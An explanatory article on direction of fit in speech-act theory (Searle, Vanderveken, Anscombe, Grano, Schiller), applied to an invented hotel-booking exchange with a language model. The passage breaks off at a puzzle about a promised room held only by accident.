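# Direction of fit in speech acts, and how it applies to prompts and language model outputs

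## Background: speech acts, direction of fit and the parts of a chatbot exchange

Direction of fit is a term from the philosophy of language for whether an utterance has to match the world or the world has to match the utterance. A report is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. If the world doesn't match an order, the order still stands and somebody has failed to carry it out. The American philosopher John Searle used this difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) to help sort the things people do with words into five classes, and he later built it into a formal theory with the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken.

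Much of the text that people exchange with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, looks like orders, reports, promises and apologies. Because one side of the exchange is a program, it is less clear than in a conversation between two people whether this text has the direction of fit that goes with those acts, and what would give it that direction.

A speech act, which the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin called an illocutionary act, is what a speaker does in saying something, such as stating, asking, ordering, promising or resigning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes this from merely uttering words. Someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has promised nothing, because he doesn't mean it. Someone testing a microphone in a windowless room can say "It's raining", and even be right, without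 asserting anything. The encyclopedia therefore defines a speech act as a type of act that a speaker can perform by meaning that he is performing it. Resigning and asserting fit this definition, but convincing does not, since nobody convinces a listener just by saying "I hereby convince you" and meaning it. One might also doubt whether a chatbot means the sentences it produces.

### Force and content

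Searle divides a speech act into its propositional content, which is the state of affairs the words represent, and its illocutionary force, which is how the speaker puts that content forward. Let p stand for *the door is shut*. A porter who reports "The door is shut" states p. A guest who says "Shut the door!" orders the porter to make p true, and a porter who answers "I'll shut it" promises to make p true. Searle writes the general form as F(p), where F is the force, so the three utterances are state(p), order(p) and promise(p).

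The example is slightly simplified. Strictly, Searle gives an order the content that the hearer does some future action, and a promise the content that the speaker does one. The guest's content would then be *you shut the door* and the porter's *I shut the door*, and the three utterances would share only the state the door is in or ends up in. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, give a pair whose content is the same even on the strict account. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" both have the content that the hearer will leave the room, but the first is ordinarily a prediction and the second an order. Searle and Vanderveken also give a pair with the same force but different content, the questions "Are you going to the movies?" and "When will you see John?"

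An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two arguments against treating force as an unspoken part of the content. Suppose an employer says "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and she means it as a prediction. If she had really said "I predict you'll be more punctual", she would contradict herself by adding "I don't mean that as a prediction". The addition is odd, but it isn't a contradiction. The second argument is that this view leads to a regress. "I predict you'll be more punctual" is itself a sentence put forward with some force, presumably that of an assertion, so by the same reasoning she must really have said "I assert that I predict you'll be more punctual", and so on without end.

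Grammar is an unreliable clue to force. The employer's sentence is in the indicative mood, like "The door is shut", whether she is forecasting or threatening. Someone who overhears only the words "shut the door" can't tell whether they are an order, because they may be part of "I intend to shut the door". Hearers combine mood with intonation and context to judge force, but typed text lacks intonation.

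Linguists have since refined the account of content. On one approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question expresses a set of propositions, one for each complete answer ("No doors are shut", "One door is shut", and so on). An imperative expresses a property, which the addressee adds to her to-do list once she accepts it. The distinction between what a speaker puts forward and how she puts it forward still holds, and the simpler F(p) is enough for comparing statements with orders and promises.

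### Direction of fit

Searle illustrates direction of fit with an example Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man goes to the supermarket with a list from his wife that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. When they leave the store, the two lists are identical, but the shopper had to make his purchases fit his list, while the detective had to make his list fit the purchases. Searle says the detective's list has the word-to-world direction of fit, which he writes as ↓, and the shopper's list has the world-to-word direction, which he writes as ↑.

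The two lists differ in how a mistake is corrected. Suppose both say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops instead. The detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops", but the shopper can't put things right with his wife by making the same change to his. We can test other utterances by imagining a mismatch and asking which side has to change. *Against representations with two directions of fit* quotes Anscombe's proviso that the mismatch, and it alone, must constitute the mistake. If the wife wrote "butter" when she wanted margarine, she also made a mistake, but it was in what she asked for and is no reason to treat her list as a record. It doesn't matter who wrote the shopper's list. It serves as an order if his wife wrote it and expresses an intention if he did, but the mistake is in what he bought either way.

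The names are easy to misread because "word-to-world" sounds like movement from words to the world. According to a note in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone had this trouble with the parallel term "mind-to-world". He kept having to remember that it is short for "mind-to-fit-world", because it reads more naturally as the direction of causation. Likewise, "word-to-world" means that the words are to fit the world, and "world-to-word" means that the world is to fit the words. Causation usually runs in the opposite direction to the order in the name. The bacon in the cart causes the detective to write "bacon" on a list (word-to-world), while the word on the shopper's list helps cause the bacon to end up in the cart (world-to-word).

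The two lists have the same content, so their directions of fit must come from something else. Searle holds that direction of fit comes from an act's force, specifically from its illocutionary point, which is the purpose of that type of act.

The phrase "direction of fit" is older than this use of it. Austin (1953), in *How to Talk*, imagines a simple language whose sentences all have the form of "1227 is a rhombus", where a numeral picks out an item and a word names its type. A speaker may start with the item and look for a name to fit it, or start with the name and look for an item. Austin calls this a difference in direction of fit and compares it to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut. For example, one person hands over a specimen and asks what it is, and the answer is "a daphnia" (a water flea). Another hands over a slide and asks which thing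 on it is the daphnia. By the shopping-list test, both answers have the same direction of fit, because if the creature turns out to be something else, it is the answer that needs correcting. Austin's distinction separates kinds of assertion and does not cover orders or promises.

Philosophers also apply direction of fit to attitudes. In a formulation by Mark Platts, which Sobel and Copp discuss, beliefs should change to fit the world, and the world, crudely, should change to fit our desires.

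### How a language model is made and addressed

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on a very large number of adjustable values in the model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts those values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

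A model with only this training continues documents. Given "I need a double room for 12 May", it may well continue the guest's letter, since its training data included letters. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which they train the model on example conversations. They also collect judgements on its replies, either from people who choose the better of two replies or from an automated judge, which can be another model or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. They then adjust the model to make the favoured kind of reply more probable. Work on improving models increasingly concentrates on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. After post-training, the model replies in the manner of an assistant, which says "I", offers help and apologises. People at the company chose much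 of that manner, or at least rewarded it.

The application through which someone uses the model sends it one long text, divided into labelled messages. In the first edition of its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) lists the labels:

- "platform" for text that OpenAI adds
- "developer", formerly "system", for text from whoever built the application
- "user" for input from the person using it
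- "assistant" for the model's own output
- "tool" for material that comes back from other software

The application sets these labels, and the model generates only the content under its own label. The system prompt is text that the company deploying the model places before the user's messages, and users often never see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to obey instructions from developers and users, except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

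A label is only a rough guide to who wrote the text. OpenAI describes the "user" label as covering input from end users and as a catch-all for data given to the model. A web page, contract or email that the user didn't write can therefore reach the model under the "user" label, as part of the same sequence of text as everything else.

Some model output is addressed to software. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function, such as one that makes reservations, and supplies the details the function needs. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the function and feeds the result back into the conversation. The model still only produces text, so whether the reservation book changes depends on the software and on whether the hotel has connected it to the book.

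### An invented booking

Suppose a hotel has set up a model in this way to serve its guests. The system prompt contains two lines, (1) "You are the booking assistant of the Harbour Hotel." and (2) "Never quote a price without tax." A guest writes (3) "I need a double room for 12 May," and attaches an email containing the line (4) "Please confirm by phone." The guest may not have written the email, and it is unclear from the line who is supposed to confirm.

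The model answers (5) "A double room costs 140 euros including tax." and (6) "I will hold the room until six." Then it produces (7), a tool call that books the room. The call names the hotel's booking function and gives the room type and the date, and the software runs it. The model finishes with (8) "Your booking is confirmed." and (9) "Sorry for the wait."

Five of the nine lines, (1), (3), (5), (6) and (8), are in the indicative mood, but this does not show that all five are like the detective's list. Suppose the guest arrives at five and the room has gone to somebody else. If (6) was a forecast of what the hotel's system would do, it was false, but if it was a promise, the fault lies in what happened to the room and not in the words. The sentence allows both readings, so something else has to settle which is right.

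The direction of fit of these nine lines may depend only on the kind of act each one is. If so, (6), said by a booking assistant to a guest, has the direction of fit of acts of its kind, whatever attitudes or model states lie behind it. Direction of fit may instead depend on the beliefs and intentions of people, such as the manager who had the system prompt written, the guest who relies on the answer, or the staff of the company that trained the model. Or it may depend on states of the model itself, if it has states that do for its output what a belief or an intention does for a person's words.

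## Sorting an utterance into Searle's five classes

If direction of fit comes from the kind of act, we need to know what kind of act "I will hold the room until six" is before we can work out its fit. Using Searle's taxonomy, we first identify the act's illocutionary point, or purpose, which determines its direction of fit. We then check that the speaker expresses the attitude that goes with that kind of act, and that the act allows this kind of content. If either check fails, we probably misidentified the point.

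A guest tells the porter, "Bring my bags up at ten." The point is to get the porter to do something, so the porter's actions have to match the words, and the direction of fit is world-to-word (↑). The guest expresses a wish, and the content is a future action by the porter. These features are all consistent with an order or a request.

### Why the point comes first

Searle lists twelve ways in which speech acts differ. One is strength, as when we insist on going to the movies rather than suggest it. Another is the relative status of speaker and hearer. When a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is probably an order, but if the private asks the general, it can only be a request or a suggestion. Searle bases his taxonomy mainly on three of the twelve: point, direction of fit and expressed attitude. He treats point as basic.

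The point of an act differs from what a particular speaker hopes to achieve by it. A receptionist might quote a high price to make a rude guest leave, but he has still only told her what the room costs. The point is also only one part of the act's force. A request and a command have the same point, since both are attempts to get the hearer to do something, but they differ in force.

An utterance's direction of fit follows from its point. Once we know that an order is an attempt to get the hearer to act, we also know that any mismatch should be fixed by the hearer acting, not by changing the words. But we can't infer the point from the direction of fit. If we know only that the world has to match an utterance, we can't tell whether the guest has asked for the bags or the porter has promised to bring them.

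This is also why Searle couldn't build the taxonomy on direction of fit alone, though he says it would have been elegant. Fit has only four possible values (↓, ↑, both and neither), and he finds five classes. He says sorting by the attitude expressed would get us "quite a long way". Statements, explanations and deductions express belief, orders and prayers express desire, and promises and threats express intention, so this method does separate promises from orders. But in his view, declaring war expresses no particular attitude, and thanks and apologies belong together even though they express different ones.

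### The five classes and their formulas

| Class | Point | Fit | Expressed attitude | Content | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | commit the speaker to something's being so | ↓ | belief | any proposition | ⊢↓B(p) |
| Directives | try to get the hearer to do something | ↑ | want or wish | a future action of the hearer | !↑W(H does A) |
| Commissives | commit the speaker to doing something | ↑ | intention | a future action of the speaker | C↑I(S does A) |
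| Expressives | express an attitude to a fact taken for granted | none | varies | something about the speaker or hearer | E∅(P)(S/H + property) |
| Declarations | make the content true by performing the act | both | none | a proposition | D↕∅(p) |

Each formula gives the point, the direction of fit, the attitude and the content, in that order. In the formula for assertives, ⊢ (which Searle borrows from the logician Gottlob Frege) marks the point, B stands for belief and p for the proposition. Belief and commitment come in degrees, and Searle allows that they may even be zero. Guessing that Bill stole the money, suggesting it as a hypothesis and solemnly swearing to it are all assertives. Boasts and complaints are assertives that also concern the speaker's interests.

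In the formula for directives, the exclamation mark stands for the point, W for wanting, H for the hearer and A for the action. Directives range from mild invitations to fierce demands. Permission fits the class awkwardly because, as Searle admits, permitting something only removes a restriction and isn't strictly an attempt to get anyone to do it, though "I permit you to leave" has the same grammar as "I order you to leave".

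For commissives, C marks the point, I stands for intention and S for the speaker. Commissives have the same direction of fit as directives, and Searle would have liked to merge the two classes, but he kept them separate because he couldn't make either of two proposed analyses work. The first, which he credits to Julian Boyd, treats a promise as a request to oneself. But a porter who promises to bring up the bags commits himself to doing it, and he needn't be trying to get himself to do it. William Alston and John Kearns suggested the second, which treats a request as putting the hearer under an obligation, much as a promise puts the speaker under one. But a guest can ask a porter for a favour that the porter is free to refuse.

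In the formula for expressives, E marks the point, and ∅ replaces the arrow because expressives have no direction of fit. The capital P in brackets stands for whichever attitude the speaker expresses, such as gratitude or regret, unlike the small p, which stands for a proposition. "S/H + property" means that the content ascribes some property to the speaker or the hearer. So I can congratulate you on your good looks or on your son's winning a race, but not on Newton's first law of motion, unless some very special story connects you to it.

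Searle gives expressives no direction of fit because the speaker takes the content for granted. If I apologise for stepping on your toe, I am not claiming that I stepped on it or trying to make it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle and Vanderveken later described these acts as having a "null" direction of fit, which is not obviously the same as having none. The difference hardly matters for sorting, since on either description neither the words nor the world has to change to match the other.

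In the last formula, D marks the point of a declaration, ↕ shows that the fit runs both ways, and ∅ now marks the absence of an attitude. If the right person says "You're fired" in the right circumstances, the hearer loses the job. Searle unpacks the sentence as "I declare: your employment is (hereby) terminated", which separates the force from the content. He keeps an arrow because a declaration aims at a match between words and world. It achieves the match by being performed, without describing an existing fact or getting anyone to bring about a new one.

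Declarations almost always need an institution, such as the law, a church or a company, and a speaker with the right position in it, so a hotel guest can't fire the porter. Searle makes exceptions for declarations about language itself, such as defining or abbreviating a term, and for supernatural ones, as when God says "Let there be light."

### Three tests and their limits

Searle's simplest test for an assertive is whether we can literally call it true or false. "Breakfast starts at seven" passes, while "Bring my bags up" doesn't. He warns that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an assertive. Some declarations also pass, such as the umpire's call discussed below. Philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia also disagree about whether sentences such as "I promise to meet you tomorrow" can be true. E. J. Lemmon argued that saying such a sentence guarantees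 its truth. If he is right, even a promise can be true.

"Correct" may be a better test word than "true". *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports* (Grano 2026) examines a proposal by the linguist Friederike Moltmann, who notes that we call guesses and hypotheses correct, though it sounds odd to call them true. A story may be true, but we don't call it correct, because its aim is to entertain. Someone who calls a request correct may mean that it was properly worded or addressed, but not that the hearer has complied.

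Another test is to deny the attitude and see whether the result sounds odd. "The room is ready, but I don't believe it is" sounds odd, and so does "I promise to hold the room, but I have no intention of doing so". They aren't contradictions, since the room may be ready whatever the speaker believes. The oddity disappears in the third person, as in "He said the room was ready, but he didn't believe it". The test therefore identifies the attitude a speaker expresses, not whether he has it, since a liar also expresses belief.

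Unfortunately, this test is weakest in cases like the hotel example, where we most need it. Adding "but I don't intend to" to "I will hold the room until six" sounds odd, which suggests a promise, but adding "but I don't believe I will" sounds just as odd, which suggests a forecast. People normally expect to do what they intend to do, so a sentence about one's own future actions sounds odd when the speaker denies either the intention or the belief.

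A third test uses the grammar that follows a verb naming the act. We state *that* something is so, order someone *to* do something, and promise *to* do something, but we apologise *for doing* something. English doesn't allow "I apologise that I stepped on your toe". Searle attributes this to apologies having no direction of fit. In his view, that-clauses and infinitives normally raise a question of fit, while a gerund like "stepping" doesn't.

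There are exceptions here as well. "I diagnose his case as appendicitis" has no that-clause, but it is an assertive. According to Searle, verbs such as "diagnose" and "describe" put the focus on the thing under discussion. "I promise that Henry will be here on Wednesday" does have a that-clause, but if genuine, it means that I will see to it that Henry comes. A larger practical problem is that most utterances contain no such verb. We can expand "I will hold the room" into "I promise to hold the room" or "I predict that I will hold the room", but we have to judge the force of the utterance before we can choose between them.

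### Direction of fit and that-clauses

Following Moltmann's suggestion, Grano considers whether direction of fit explains the grammar of verbs that report attitudes. English speakers say "Pat believes that her son is a doctor" but "Pat wants her son to be a doctor". Many other languages also mark a difference between what follows "believe" and "want". Direction of fit might explain this difference, since beliefs and desires have opposite directions.

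Grano has to revise the rough idea before he can test it, because "Pat claims to be a doctor" has an infinitive although claims have the word-to-world fit. He counts only infinitives that can take "for" when they have their own subject. We can say "Pat begged for her son to go to medical school" but not "Pat claims for her son to be a doctor". He also excludes subjunctive that-clauses, such as the one in "I request that you be here by noon". The revised hypothesis is that verbs with the word-to-world or mind-to-world fit accept ordinary that-clauses, and verbs with the opposite fit accept "for ... to" clauses.

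"Hope" accepts both, so Grano adds a test based on the phrase "good reason". If Ann has good reason to believe that she will be a doctor one day, she probably will. Good reason to want to be a doctor instead concerns what would be good about being one. "Ann has good reason to hope that she will be a doctor" can mean that her chances are good, as with belief, but "Ann has good reason to hope to be a doctor" can't. Grano concludes that hope has both directions of fit and that the grammar helps bring out one or the other, although a reviewer of his article also heard a desire reading in the version with "that".

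Verbs of fiction are harder for the hypothesis. We say "I pretended that we were in a movie", with an ordinary that-clause, but a pretence doesn't become correct by matching the facts, and a good reason to pretend something doesn't make it likely to be true. Either these verbs have no direction of fit and fall outside the hypothesis, or the tests miss something. Grano leaves this open. He also excludes verbs like "regret", which presuppose that their content is true, and compares them with Searle's expressives.

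His results support using grammar as a clue, but a that-clause alone doesn't establish the fit, because the hypothesis only predicts a verb's grammar from its fit. Searle's example about Henry, for instance, is a promise even though it has a that-clause.

### Verbs, questions and warnings

Many mistakes in sorting come from treating verbs as if they named kinds of acts. Searle makes this complaint about Austin's earlier taxonomy, which lists "describe" in two classes. "Announce" names a manner of speaking, since one can announce an order, a promise or a report. "Insist" marks how strongly a speaker puts something. Insisting that we go to the movies is a directive, but insisting that the answer is on page 16 is an assertive. "Intend" is also on Austin's list, but intending isn't a speech act. Someone who says "I intend to leave" at most expresses an intention.

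Searle counts questions as directives because they are attempts to get the hearer to perform a speech act. On this view, a guest who asks a receptionist "When is breakfast?" wants him to tell her when breakfast is, and the content is that he does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia, however, says that asking who is at the door doesn't seem to have either direction of fit, and mentions the reading "Tell me who is at the door!" as one response. That reading explains why an unanswered question leaves something undone, even though the question itself contains no mistake.

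A warning can be a directive, as in "I warn you to stay away from my wife," or an assertive, as in "I warn you that the bull is about to charge." Searle says that it can also be both at once. In a handbook chapter on speech acts, Jerrold Sadock questions whether someone who just shouts "The bull is about to charge!" performs an act of warning, or only asserts something about the bull and alarms the hearer as an effect. The sentence has the same direction of fit on either reading, because its words have to match the world and are wrong if the bull is asleep.

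### Indirect requests

"Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the hearer's abilities, but at dinner it is normally a request. Searle's *Indirect speech acts*, a separate work, discusses how what a speaker means can differ from what the sentence means in such cases. According to an abstract from the publisher John Benjamins, he holds that the speaker performs two acts, making the request (the primary act) by asking the question (the secondary act). The question works as a request because a request makes sense only if the hearer can do what the speaker wants, and the question is about that ability.

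Sadock had argued that some of these sentences are requests by convention. His evidence was that we can say "Could you please pass the salt?" but not "It's please cold in here", even if the speaker wants someone to close the window. Against this, David Gordon and George Lakoff observed that speakers typically make indirect requests either by stating a condition on the request that concerns themselves, such as wanting the thing, or by asking about one that concerns the hearer, such as being able to do it. This pattern makes a separate convention for each sentence seem less necessary.

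The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the view of Rod Bertolet, who doubts that there is a second act. He thinks the speaker just asks a question, which gives the hearer evidence of what the speaker wants. Suppose a guest tells the receptionist, "My room is cold," and means it as a request. On Searle's account, she performs both an assertive about the room and a directive to the receptionist. On Bertolet's, she performs only the assertive, and the receptionist infers her wish from it. The encyclopedia takes a position in between, on which whether she also makes a request depends on whether she intends him to take her remark as one and gives him enough to recognise that intention.

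Even on Searle's account, her sentence performs two acts with different contents, a statement (↓) and a request (↑), so having both arrows doesn't make it a declaration. If the room is warm, her statement is false. If it is cold and the receptionist does nothing, her statement is true but her request goes unmet.

### The umpire's "out"

When a baseball umpire calls "Out!", he makes a claim about what happened on the field, and television viewers may see that he got it wrong. But the player is out for the purposes of the game unless somebody overturns the call. A judge's guilty verdict works similarly. Searle explains that institutions need someone with the authority to end an argument about the facts so that the next step, such as releasing or jailing the defendant, can follow.

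Searle calls these acts representative declarations, since "representative" was his name for assertives in 1975. Their formula is Dᵣ↓↕B(p), where the small r marks the combined point, ↓ is the fit of an assertive and ↕ is the fit of a declaration. Unlike ordinary declarations, they express belief, so an umpire can lie in making a call, while someone who declares war can lie about his reasons but not in the declaration itself.

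Because of these cases, the true-or-false test can't separate assertives from declarations. To find out whether an utterance is also a declaration, we have to ask what happens if it is mistaken. If a spectator wrongly shouts "Out!", he has made a false statement and the game goes on as before, but if the umpire wrongly calls a player out, the player still has to leave the base.

### Are assertions really directives?

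One challenge to the taxonomy is that assertives may not be a separate class from directives. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1940 that in adult life "all speech…is, in intention, in the imperative mood", and that we should put "know that" in front of a statement. "Breakfast starts at seven" would then amount to "Know that breakfast starts at seven!" Henry Schiller defends a modified version of this idea in *Directing Thought* (2025). He argues that whatever makes an act an assertion also makes it a directive, though he doesn't claim that statements are grammatically commands.

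The argument starts from the view that a speaker's intentions determine which speech act she performs. On that view, to assert something is to intend the hearer to take it on board, partly because he recognises this intention. To direct someone is to intend him to do something for practical reasons, such as its usefulness or the speaker's authority. Schiller grants that if taking something on board meant believing it, assertions wouldn't be directives, since belief is based on evidence rather than practical reasons.

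He then turns to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, the information that participants accept for the purposes of their conversation, whether or not they believe it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini" at a party. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, but he goes along with the description for the practical reason that correcting it would only interrupt the conversation. If the aim of an assertion is this kind of acceptance, the speaker is trying to get the hearer to do something, namely to act as though the assertion were true.

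Stalnaker's account also covers conjectures and ironic remarks, so one could object that it can't be a full account of assertion. Schiller replies that it doesn't have to be. If every assertion is at least a proposal of this kind, then every assertion is a directive, whatever else it is. He admits that we sometimes want people to believe us and not merely go along with us, as when we tell friends we care for them. He thinks the account may fit only conversations in which people are working something out together.

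Searle would probably reject the starting point. He says in the 1975 paper that statements are not by definition attempts to produce effects in hearers. If a receptionist says "Breakfast starts at seven" to a guest who plainly isn't listening, and he doesn't care whether she takes it in, he has still stated when breakfast starts. It is a statement because he has committed himself to its being true.

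But even if Schiller is right, the word-to-world fit remains. Suppose the guest accepts that breakfast starts at seven, sets her alarm and comes down to a locked dining room. She has done everything the supposed directive required, but the receptionist still has to correct his mistake by changing what he said. So he would have made an assertive with the content *p* as well as a directive with the content that the guest accepts *p*. We need the word-to-world fit to explain how the assertive can fail when the directive succeeds.

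### Four lines from a human receptionist

Lines (5), (6), (8) and (9) of the hotel example came from a model. Suppose instead that a human receptionist says them at the desk, after entering the booking himself.

"A double room costs 140 euros including tax" (5) is an assertive, ⊢↓B(a double room costs 140 euros including tax). The receptionist commits himself to a fact about the hotel's prices. If the price list says 150, he has to correct what he said, even if the hotel decides to honour the lower price as a courtesy. If the owner were at the desk and set the price by naming it, the sentence would be a declaration, and an old price list would be no evidence against it.

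"Sorry for the wait" (9) is an expressive. The attitude is regret and the content is that the guest had to wait, so the formula becomes E∅(regret)(H had to wait). If the guest didn't wait, the apology is out of place, but it isn't a false report, and it doesn't require anyone to make the guest wait. The apology fits the 1975 formula even if the receptionist didn't cause the delay, because the formula only requires some property of the speaker or the hearer, and having had to wait is a property of the guest. A course page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives a narrower version of Searle's rules, on which people apologise only for their own past acts, but notes that they also apologise for their children's behaviour and for things beyond their control.

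"I will hold the room until six" (6) could be a forecast or a promise, and the denial test doesn't decide between them. Searle's earlier conditions for promising, which Sadock sets out, are more useful. The hearer must prefer that the speaker do the thing, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The guest wants the room held, and a busy hotel might otherwise give it away. Holding it is also the receptionist's own future action. So (6) is most naturally a commissive, C↑I(S holds the room until six). If he had said "The computer will probably hold the room until six", he would only have been predicting what a machine would do.

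The class of "Your booking is confirmed" (8) depends on the hotel's rules. If a booking counts as confirmed once it is in the book, the receptionist is reporting something that has already happened, and (8) is an assertive, ⊢↓B(the booking is confirmed). If a booking counts as confirmed only when a member of staff tells the guest so, he confirms it by saying (8), which makes it a declaration, D↕∅(the booking is confirmed). Suppose he forgot to write the booking in the book. Under the first rule, his sentence is false and he owes the guest a correction, but under the second, she has a confirmed booking and the hotel has to find her a room.

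## When a speech act succeeds and when it is satisfied

Whether somebody has performed a speech act is a separate question from whether the words and the world end up matching. If a receptionist promises to hold a room until six but sells it at four, he has still made a promise, since otherwise he could not have broken it. In their 1985 book, Searle and Vanderveken define illocutionary force precisely enough to answer both questions, and they add a third, whether the speaker performed the act properly.

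In *Meaning and Speech Acts* (1990–91), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vanderveken calls illocutionary acts the "primary units of meaning" in the use and comprehension of language. He adds in a French text that a speaker's intention to perform the act is part of what the speaker means and wants the audience to understand. On this view, a theory that gives only the truth conditions of sentences leaves out part of their meaning, such as the fact that "Will you hold the room?" is used to ask something.

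### Seven components of force

Besides the point, Searle and Vanderveken list six other components of force. Two forces are the same only if they agree on all seven.

| Component | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point | the purpose of this type of act | a promise commits the speaker, while an order is an attempt to get the hearer to act |
| Strength of the point | how strongly the speaker pursues that purpose | insisting that a guest leave is stronger than suggesting it |
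| Mode of achievement | any special way in which the speaker has to achieve the point | to testify is to assert something in one's capacity as a witness |
| Content conditions | which contents the force allows | a prediction has to be about the future |
| Preparatory conditions | what the speaker takes for granted | someone who reminds a guest of a fact presupposes that she once knew it and may have forgotten |
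| Sincerity conditions | the attitude the speaker expresses | a complaint is an assertion that also expresses dissatisfaction |
| Strength of the sincerity conditions | how strong an attitude the speaker expresses | imploring expresses a stronger desire than requesting |

Searle and Vanderveken measure the two strengths in whole numbers. Asserting and requesting get 0, suggesting gets −1, and swearing, commanding and imploring get +1.

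For example, suppose a guest asks a porter to carry her bags upstairs. Her request has the directive point with strength 0, and its mode of achievement leaves him free to refuse. Its content is a future action by the porter. She presupposes that he can carry the bags and expresses an ordinary desire for him to do so.

If the hotel manager says the same words to the porter and invokes her authority over him, the mode of achievement changes and the request becomes a command. Two other components also change. The manager presupposes that she has this authority, which adds a preparatory condition, and the strength of the point rises to +1. The desire need not be any stronger, and she may care less about the bags than the guest did.

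A speaker can give an order by invoking power alone, whereas a command requires authority. A robber who tells the receptionist to open the till gives an order, but not a command. The guest has neither power nor authority over the porter, but she can still reach a strength of +1 by imploring him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imploring differs from requesting only in the strength of the desire, but on Searle and Vanderveken's scale the stronger desire also makes the attempt stronger.

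Searle and Vanderveken propose that we can build every possible force from five primitive ones, one for each point, by adding content, preparatory or sincerity conditions, restricting the mode of achievement, or raising or lowering the strengths. If ! is the primitive directive force, suggesting is [−1]!, the same force with its strengths lowered by one. Advising is [Σ][−1]!, where Σ is the presupposition that the action would be good for the hearer. English has no verb for [Σ][+1]!, the strong version of advising. "Urge" comes close, but we can urge people to do things that are not in their interest.

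Searle and Vanderveken hold that an added condition makes a new force only if it matters generally in human conversation, as time, status and people's interests do. Otherwise, no two utterances would have the same force, since any two differ in some respect. English once had a verb "macarize", meaning to call someone happy, but they count macarizing as plain assertion. Under this rule, the number of forces depends partly on judgement, as they more or less admit when they say that other beings might find different categories significant.

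### Performing an act and performing it badly

For the manager's command to succeed, she must try to get the porter to act by invoking authority she has. The content of her command must concern his future action, and she must take for granted what anyone giving a command takes for granted and express a desire that he act. A successful command is free of defects if what she takes for granted is true and she really has that desire.

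A guest who tries to command the porter fails to give a command at all, because she has no authority over him. If the manager tells him to carry a trunk that is too heavy for him, she does give a command, but it is defective because she wrongly presupposed that he could carry the trunk. According to Searle and Vanderveken, a successful act is defective only if a preparatory condition doesn't hold or the speaker lacks the attitude she expresses. A lie is therefore a successful but defective assertion, and so is a statement made on very weak evidence.

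Searle and Vanderveken give every speech act one of three values in a given context: the speaker performs it, tries and fails, or doesn't try. The last two are separate because a receptionist who says nothing about holding a room has made no promise, but he hasn't tried and failed to make one.

They avoid Austin's words "felicitous" and "infelicitous" because "infelicitous" covers both failed acts and defective ones. This disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Austin divided infelicities into misfires, where the speaker performs no act, and abuses, where the speaker performs one improperly. Its example of a misfire is someone with no authority over the liner QEII who says, "I declare this ship the *Noam Chomsky*." Its example of an abuse is a promise to meet for lunch by someone who doesn't intend to come.

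Searle and Vanderveken assume that the hearer understands, but some acts need more from the hearer than understanding. In the encyclopedia's example, nobody can bet you 100 dollars on an election unless you accept the bet.

The 1985 book also changes Searle's account of declarations. His earlier formula assigned them no attitude, but in the book they express both a belief that the utterance brings about the change and a desire that it do so, which means they can be insincere. Searle and Vanderveken imagine a man who thinks he has no power to marry people and goes through the ceremony only to fool a couple. He does have the power without knowing it, so the couple are married even though he neither believes that he is marrying them nor wants to.

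### What satisfaction requires

Searle and Vanderveken call a match between an act's content and the world "success of fit", though the more common word is satisfaction. In their formal definition, an act F(P) is satisfied in a context if the speaker performs it there and P is true in the world where he speaks. It is unsatisfied if he performs it and P is false, and neither if he doesn't perform it.

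An act with the word-to-world fit (↓) is satisfied exactly when its content is true, regardless of how it came to be true. If a receptionist invents a price to get rid of a guest and happens to name the right one, his statement is defective because he had no grounds for it, but it is still satisfied.

Acts with the world-to-word fit (↑) are also satisfied only if their content is true, but performing them doesn't make it true. The manager's command succeeds even if the porter ignores it. The words for the result depend on the act's force. Hearers obey or disobey commands and grant or refuse requests, while speakers keep or break promises.

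Declarations (↕) are the only speech acts whose success guarantees their satisfaction. If someone without the authority to fire people says "You're fired", the speaker has not performed a declaration, and nobody loses a job.

Apologies and other expressives (∅) are neither satisfied nor unsatisfied, because the definition applies only to acts with a direction of fit. They can still be defective, as when a receptionist apologises for a wait that never happened and so presupposes something false.

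A false presupposition can also come from the content. Suppose a guest says, "Bring up my red suitcase," but has no red suitcase. Searle and Vanderveken count this as a failure of fit, so the request is unsatisfied. They say they do this for logical convenience, and that one could instead treat the content as neither true nor false.

A speech act made on a condition differs from one whose content is a conditional. "If it rains, I bet you five euros that the match is off" is a bet made on a condition, and on a dry day nobody wins or loses. "I bet you five euros that if it rains, the match is off" is an outright bet on a conditional. In Searle and Vanderveken's logic, that conditional counts as true on a dry day, so the speaker would win. The same distinction applies to orders. If a manager tells the receptionist "If a guest asks the price, include the tax" and no guest asks all day, the natural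 reading is that the receptionist has neither obeyed nor disobeyed the manager.

### A room held by accident

At noon, a receptionist promises a guest, "I will hold the room until six," and then forgets. At four, he tries to sell the room to someone else, but a computer fault blocks the sale. The guest arrives at five and gets her room. Has the receptionist kept his promise?

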